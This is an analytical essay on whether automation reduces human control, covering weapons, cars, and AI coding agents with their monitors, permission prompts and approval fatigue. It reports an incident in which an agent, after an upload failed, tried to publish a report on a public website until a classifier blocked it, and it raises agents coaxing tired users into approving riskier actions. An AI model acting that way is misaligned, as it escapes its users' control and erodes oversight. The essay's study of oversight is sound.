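The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can identify and fire at targets with very little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, as reported in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, a battery locked on to another American fighter, and its pilot bombed the radar.

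The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", according to MIT Technology Review. The board thought such a design would be necessary under heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, according to SpaceNews. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even a very accurate system can be dangerous. If each sortie had passed a Patriot once and the software had mistaken just one in 5,000 for a missile, it would have misidentified about eight friendly aircraft, nearly as many as the real missiles.

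Operators also lacked information. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very badly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded, a loss similar to the one Bainbridge described.

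The board recommended "more operator involvement and control". This case therefore fits the trade-off better than the 737 MAX does, because the board wanted people to take back part of the decision to fire. Better communications would have helped whoever made that decision, but an automatic battery could still have fired before anyone used them. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* likewise says that effective control of a Patriot means operators, not the automated system, make the final decision on whether to shoot. It adds that crews need enough expertise to use that authority.

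Shneiderman has some difficulty placing the Patriot on his chart. He lists its mistakes among the disasters of excessive autonomy, but he also groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers as systems under full machine control. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the situation. A battery facing twenty missiles at once may need to fire automatically, but the same battery needs a person to decide when many friendly aircraft are nearby. A designer therefore can't settle the matter by giving the weapon one permanent position on the chart.

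### A driver with every control

In 2016, a Tesla running Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Shneiderman quotes the accident investigators' warning against introducing automation "because we can" without enough thought for the people using it. He adds that the name Autopilot suggests more than the system can do, and that its designers let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention.

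The Tesla driver had excellent means to intervene, with a view of the road and a steering wheel and brake pedal that worked immediately. Drivers of such cars mostly need a reason to keep watching the road after hours without a problem. A stricter attention warning or a more modest name for the system might give them one without making the car do less. But the accident also illustrates what defenders of the trade-off have in mind, since the driver kept all the controls and was not ready to use them.

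In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to specialists in automated vehicles, Norman (2014) argued that this problem is worse in cars than in aircraft. An airline crew usually has minutes to respond and trains regularly in simulators. A driver at 60 miles per hour covers about 90 feet every second, may have one or two seconds to react, and has probably had no training since passing a driving test.

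Norman still called himself a fan of fully automated cars, which he expected to greatly reduce deaths and injuries. He thought the danger was partial automation. Until cars could handle everything, he wanted people to keep deciding where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, while the machine did the precise steering and braking. Drivers would then always be doing something, and would not suddenly have to start paying attention in an emergency. This is close to Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high control, but Norman recommends it only for the transition to cars whose occupants are just passengers.

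### Six levels of driving

Most discussions of automated cars use the levels that SAE first published in 2014:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving |
| 1 | The car steers or controls its speed, and the person does the rest |
| 2 | The car does both, and the person must supervise constantly |
| 3 | The car drives in certain conditions, and the person must take over when asked |
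| 4 | The car drives in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a person could |

Shneiderman's complaint that these levels are zero-sum is understandable. Each step up takes some control away from the driver, and the scale has no obvious place for a car in which both the machine and the person have a lot of control.

SAE defends its levels as a description of who is driving, not a goal. Since 2018 its standard has stated that the numbers are labels, and that a higher number does not mean a system is better, more sophisticated or should come later. The levels apply to a feature while it is in use, so one car can operate at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in town. This description is useful to occupants, who may read a book at level 4 but not at level 2, and to a court deciding who was responsible for a crash.

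The defence is right about what the levels are for, but numbering them from 0 to 5 still makes them look like a ranking. The numbering can also mislead engineers about how hard each level is to achieve. Level 3 has turned out to be harder in some ways than level 4, because the car has to hand control back to a person who may have stopped paying attention. Few people in the industry treat level 5 as a realistic goal. John Krafcik, then head of the driverless car company Waymo, said in 2018 that he wasn't sure anyone would ever reach it, because autonomy would always have some constraint.

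Shneiderman's criticism is strongest when it addresses what SAE's levels leave out. Suppose one level 4 car lets its passenger change the route, ask for a gentler ride and stop the car at the next safe place, while another accepts only a destination. The first gives its passenger much more control, but both are level 4. So the levels don't show that automation and control trade off, and they are unsuitable for judging how much control a car gives people.

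### Looking away from the road

Norman worried about Level 2 cars in particular, which are partly automated. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies that compared manual driving with partly automated driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

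Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly with and without automation. The studies measured it with questionnaires, physical signs such as heart rate and pupil size, and a task in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. Slow responses suggest that a driver's mind is busy. Some studies found less work under automation and at least one found more, perhaps because supervising a car for a long time is tiring. An average difference near zero could therefore hide real effects in both directions.

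The results on attention were clearer. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone. They still had a steering wheel and pedals, but they were less ready to use them. This evidence from ordinary driving supports the moderate view that automation usually reduces people's ability to step in.

It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the loss is. Glancing away from the road doesn't always lead to a crash, and a car that brakes for itself may prevent some of the accidents that distraction would have caused. Vasta and Biondi also left out studies of new software and training programmes, because these can change how drivers behave. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their results describe typical level 2 driving and can't show whether a better design would keep drivers' eyes on the road.

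### Taxis without drivers

A robotaxi avoids the problem of inattentive drivers because it has no driver. Its passenger chooses a destination and may ask the car to pull over, but does not steer or brake and could not take over in an emergency.

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman accepted less driver control than his general argument suggests. He expected modest safety features, such as automatic braking, to lead eventually to "less need for driver control". Staff at his regional traffic centres would supervise thousands of cars and track near misses. The high level of human control in this plan belongs mostly to these staff.

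Robotaxis may show that passengers don't need much control to be safe. The evidence would be a lower rate of injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on the same streets in similar weather. Crashes would have to be counted the same way for both groups, because a company may log every scrape while ordinary drivers report only serious collisions. If robotaxis did well on this measure, they would belong with airbags and pacemakers, for which Shneiderman already accepts full machine control. That would undermine any general rule that safe automation needs a highly involved user, but it would not refute the trade-off, since a commuter who switches from driving to robotaxis does give up control of the driving.

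On the other reading, control has moved from the driver to the company that runs the fleet. The company decides which streets its cars may use, in what weather they run, when to change their software and when to take them off the road. The taxi driver has lost control, as the elevator operator did, but little has changed for passengers who used to take ordinary taxis, because they were never driving.

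Remote staff can have very different amounts of control under this arrangement. If they steer a moving car at 60 miles per hour, a half-second delay in the connection means that the car travels about 45 feet before it responds. It is safer for the car to handle urgent situations itself, and to stop and ask for help with less urgent ones, such as whether it may cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry. Terrence Fong's robot did much the same when it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. Staff who only answer questions can get a stuck car moving again, but they can't prevent a collision that happens in two seconds.

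The two readings are compatible because they concern different parties. A passenger may have almost no control and still be safer than before, while the company operating the fleet gains a kind of control that no taxi driver had. It can correct a fault in every car with one update or stop the whole fleet at once, but a bad update can also put the same fault into every car.

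## Whether the separation holds for AI agents

The passenger in a robotaxi names an address, and the car either gets there or doesn't. People give vaguer requests to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by choosing and taking actions themselves, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a customer database probably wants it to merge duplicate entries, but the agent could also tidy it by deleting everyone who hasn't ordered anything for two years. The user never chose between these plans and may not know there was a choice.

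Agents also act faster than people can read. Liu and Xu think that direct supervision becomes impossible when systems act faster than people can react and make decisions that people struggle to understand. An agent may also have better judgment than its user on some tasks, and the user's corrections then tend to make the result worse, as they did in the forecasting experiments. Shneiderman's favourite controls, such as previews and undo commands, suit someone who has time to look and can tell a good result from a bad one, as a person taking a photograph with a phone usually can. Someone supervising a fast, expert agent may lack both the time and the ability to judge the result, although they still know better than the agent what they wanted.

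### Ceding control by degrees

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. They sort systems into five levels. At the first, a language model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which functions to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They describe the human as in control at the lowest level, the human and the system as sharing control at the middle levels, and the system alone as in control at the highest.

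They then collected statements about agents from research, products, surveys and news articles, and asked how 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, fare as the level rises. Some results were mixed. At a higher level, for example, an accurate agent can save its user more time, but an inaccurate one makes more errors that somebody has to find. For privacy, safety and security, they saw only growing risk. A mistake in one step affects the next, and actions that each look safe can combine to cause harm. They conclude that developers should build semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, rather than fully autonomous ones.

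The paper argues from examples and from how agents work, and does not count harms at each level. Its list of who is in control has the same weakness as the older ten levels, because it infers the user's control from what the machine may decide. The list puts a coding agent that writes and runs its own code at the top, with the system in control. That seems wrong if the agent works on an isolated copy of a project, the user can stop it with one key, and no customer sees the result until a person accepts it. The paper's text is narrower than its list, because it opposes only agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A critic of the trade-off could agree with that, since it puts the danger in the missing constraints rather than in the amount of work the agent does.

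Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that higher levels of autonomy "can only be achieved via a reduction in the frequency ..." of outside direction or oversight. If autonomy means freedom from direction, this is true by definition, as it was for self-directedness. But someone who wants an agent to process 500 invoices cares about how much it can do, not how free it is. For that person, the trade-off applies only if an agent that does more work also becomes harder to oversee.

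### Wearing down the overseer

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that more automation does mean less human control, at least with the agents that companies now build. It summarises its case as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for the mechanisms it proposes varies a lot.

The first is approval fatigue. Many agents ask the user's permission before acting, and after enough of these prompts the user stops reading them. Mitchell and colleagues support this mainly with developers' accounts of supervising coding agents. Anthropic published better data the same month about Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the actions were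 probably safe. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The 17 per cent is more worrying, because it means more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command before fatigue could have set in. Fatigue therefore doesn't explain most of the failure. The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that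 replaces these prompts.

The second mechanism is the volume of material to review. An overseer may have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its changes of plan and the messages between its parts. Mitchell and colleagues argue this mostly from the nature of the task, but they also cite a study of experienced developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are sensible for someone who can't read everything, but they mean that the developer is no longer checking the work itself.

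The evidence for lost skill is the weakest, at least as it applies to agents. One cited study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that programmers become worse at spotting bad commands. Bainbridge's plant operators are a closer comparison. People use agents enough for skills to fade, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Researchers could test for the loss by asking developers to find planted faults without help, before and after a year of such use.

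Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will favour such summaries, and the next users will check even less. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has observed.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a person reads a search result before deciding what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They are right that this is a harder job, but most of their remedies would not change the agent's share of the work. Agents could present related changes in one finished batch instead of prompting for each action. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work unaided,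 and plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. If these remedies work, the damage comes from how companies arrange oversight, and more automation need not cause it.

### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person can carefully check 60. By checking actions at random, the person would cover 10 per cent of them. They would cover everything if the agent took 60 actions an hour, and 1 per cent if it took 6,000. They could instead approve all 600 actions individually, but they would have six seconds for each and would reach the fiftieth prompt in five minutes.

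Not every action needs a careful check, however. Say that 480 of the 600 are edits to files that the user can restore from a saved copy. The user can look at the overall result later and undo what they don't like. Limits set in advance settle another 70. The agent may spend up to £20 with approved suppliers, which covers 60 purchases, and it may not email anyone outside the company, which stops 10 messages. That leaves 50 consequential actions, such as changing a customer's contract, for the person to check:

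| Arrangement | Actions to check each hour | Share the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 600 | 10% |
| Leave reversible actions until later | 120 | 50% |
| Also settle some by limits set in advance | 50 | 100% |

If three of the 600 actions are harmful and all three are among the 50, the person now sees all three before they happen. With random checks, they would have seen one in ten. The agent still carries out up to 590 of its 600 actions, so the person gains much more control with almost no loss of automation.

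That gain has a limit. If the agent takes *s* actions an hour, a proportion *q* of them need a person, and the person can check *r* an hour, the share they can cover is

*r* / (*q* × *s*), up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

In the example *q* is 50/600, or one in twelve, so the person can keep up with an agent that takes up to 720 actions an hour, compared with 60 under the first arrangement. But if engineers make the agent ten times faster and the mix of actions stays the same, 500 actions an hour need checking and coverage drops to 12 per cent. Designers would have to cut *q* to 1 per cent to restore full coverage. They therefore have to keep reducing *q* as agents get faster, and there is no guarantee that they will.

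The example also rests on assumptions that favour the design. A person or program has to sort the actions, and if it misses one consequential action in ten, five an hour go ahead unreviewed. Undoing a change to a file doesn't undo a decision that a manager made from the wrong figures in it. The calculation also assumes that careful review catches harmful actions. If the reviewer caught only 17 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, they would see all three harmful actions each hour but stop only about one every two hours.

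### Letting software do the checking

A company can also have another program check an agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow and which to block. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

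The classifier was tested on the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 people, and it blocked 937 of those commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it let through. Adding the testers as a second check on single commands would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic also compared ordinary-use sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

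A person who hands over the job of approving actions gives up a decision, as the sceptic about shared control would point out. How much control they lose depends on what they can still do. They can add actions that the classifier must always block, take back manual approval with a keystroke, or stop the agent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. But most users know little about how the classifier decides, and Anthropic can change it, so some control has moved to the company, much as it does with a fleet of robotaxis. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

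### One agent, five roles

A developer who has a capable agent doesn't have to let it act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice that designers can make separately from the agent's capability. To illustrate, they imagine one agent with the same model, the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and give the user five different roles:

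| User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over any part |
| Consultant | Plans and works, asking for advice | Comments, pauses it and requests changes |
| Approver | Works until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses |
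| Observer | Does everything | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues show that a more capable agent need not leave its user with less control. They don't show the same for automation, the work the machine actually carries out. Further down the table, the agent does more of the job and the user has fewer ways to change it, as the trade-off assumption predicts.

The consultant and observer roles are better evidence for Shneiderman's view. The agent does nearly the same work in both, planning the research, finding the sources and writing the report. But a consultant has much more control, and can pause the agent, send it back over earlier steps and tell it to leave the statistics until later, while an observer can only watch it or switch it off. Using that control takes time and attention, which people hope to save by using an agent.

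Other researchers have adopted the same distinction. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations rate what an agent can do and what they allow it to do on separate scales, so that the first rating informs the second but does not determine it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify and test agents, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests.

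Feng and colleagues suggest a test that only partly avoids this problem. An evaluator first runs the agent alone. If it fails too many tasks, the evaluator lets a person approve or refuse its actions, then give advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass. An agent designed to wait for approval would stall when run alone and so get a lower level, as it should. But an agent that isn't good enough to work alone would get a lower level too. The test also doesn't measure whether the agent changes course when the person tells it to, which matters more for control.

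They leave open the problem of approvers rubber-stamping actions. They also raise the possibility that an agent with aims of its own, unlike an elevator, could take advantage of bored users and gradually get them to approve riskier actions.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people oversee Claude Code as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

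Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' strategy. New users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, overseeing an agent means being in a position to intervene, and approving every step is only one way to do that.

Part of the change may have more ordinary causes. According to Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless users changed the setting, so some users may simply have got round to choosing the setting they preferred. People who found the agent unreliable had probably also given up long before their 750th session. And a user who isn't stopping to approve each action has more opportunities to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean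 closer attention.

The more important difference is that an agent that doesn't need approval carries on if the user does nothing, as at level 6 of the old ten-level list. If it is editing files in a saved project, a user who notices a mistake ten minutes later can stop it and restore them with little loss, but stopping it is too late if it has deleted the only copy of a database. Fewer approvals and more interruptions therefore look like a change in the form of control when the work is reversible, but they reduce control when it isn't, unless something else stops the agent first.

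The length of a turn also matters. jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, gives a median of 45 seconds. The agent in the invented example would take seven or eight actions in that time, which a user can easily review. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In 45 minutes that agent would take 450 actions. The notes also report that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These requests help a user who can't watch all the time, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

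People seem to look harder at some decisions than others. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, against 3 per cent of single actions. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and rejecting one can prevent hundreds of wrong actions later. The difference suggests that people use their control where it most affects the result. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, because some of the rejections were probably requests for a small change.

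Oversight of this kind still takes work. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Anthropic's report on its own staff, which found that managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output accounted for 22 per cent of the company's agent sessions, up from 10 per cent six months earlier. Neely warns that Anthropic's staff are hardly typical, but the figure fits Sheridan and Verplank's forecast that computers would demand more of people in some ways.

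### Failing the task

Developers have to decide what an agent should do when it can finish a job only by escaping someone's control. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

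One incident that Anthropic describes shows what such a rule would require. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing website, which would have got it to its readers. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Under Microsoft's rule, the model itself should have stopped when the upload failed and reported the failure.

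Ranking the two aims implies that they sometimes conflict, as defenders of the trade-off have always said, but not that they usually do. In most sessions an upload works, and the user gets both the finished job and the control. The ranking has a drawback only when the aims conflict, because the user then has to sort out the upload by hand.

A written rule is weak evidence of how models will behave. Microsoft's draft code of conduct is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, so nobody can yet test whether it works (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Written rules also offer little help where none applies. For example, an agent that deletes the records of every customer who hasn't ordered for two years may break no rule. Somebody also has to notice when a model does break a rule, which may be getting more difficult.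 The UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### When the cheaper design wins

Even if designers know how to build agents that do a lot and remain easy to control, customers may not choose them. Claude Code has permission checks that make the agent wait for the user, but according to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some time switched them off or told the software to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass them.

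Employers have another reason to drop such controls. Among companies and teams that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25 per cent more finished pieces of code. The keenest programmers may have switched first, so the mode may not explain the whole increase. But a manager who believes the figure will find it hard to justify asking people to approve each step.

A company has a stronger incentive to drop human reviewers if someone else pays for the mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs a company £40 an hour and prevents errors that would cost £100 an hour, of which £20 would fall on the company and £80 on its customers. The company gains £20 an hour by dropping the reviewer, although the company and its customers together lose £60. Competitors that keep their reviewers have higher costs and may have to drop them too.

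Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Businesses and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, competition will push each organisation to use it, and people will lose the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, even when each replacement looks sensible to the person making it and that person has excellent control over their agent.

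If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people could lose control even if Shneiderman is right about design. A manager with a well-designed agent is in the upper right of Shneiderman's chart, with high automation and high control. The staff whom the agent replaced aren't on the chart, though they used to have some say in how the company worked, if only because they could refuse to do the work.

In an online discussion of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. This is a serious objection, since people with good advice seldom knowingly choose a disastrous course. But advice doesn't give anyone bargaining power. A worker whose agent correctly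 predicts the loss of their job may still be unable to do much about it, and their employer, with equally good advice, may see no reason to stop automating.

Companies could also agree to compete less on this point. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Herrera (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026) that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by telling third parties how capable their models are. Such an agreement would be fragile if any one laboratory could win customers by leaving it.

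Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in aviation. An aircraft maker could save money by relying on one sensor, but the FAA no longer lets the version of the 737 MAX that did so fly, so no airline can gain an advantage from it. The FAA could insist on this because engineers can measure how hard a pilot has to pull on the control column. Oversight of agents would need a comparable test, and the planted errors that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend could provide one. An inspector would slip known faults into a company's stream of agent actions and count how many its reviewers stopped. A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would fail badly. A company that had replaced its reviewers with software might pass, so the regulator would have to decide whether it wanted a safe result or a person in charge.
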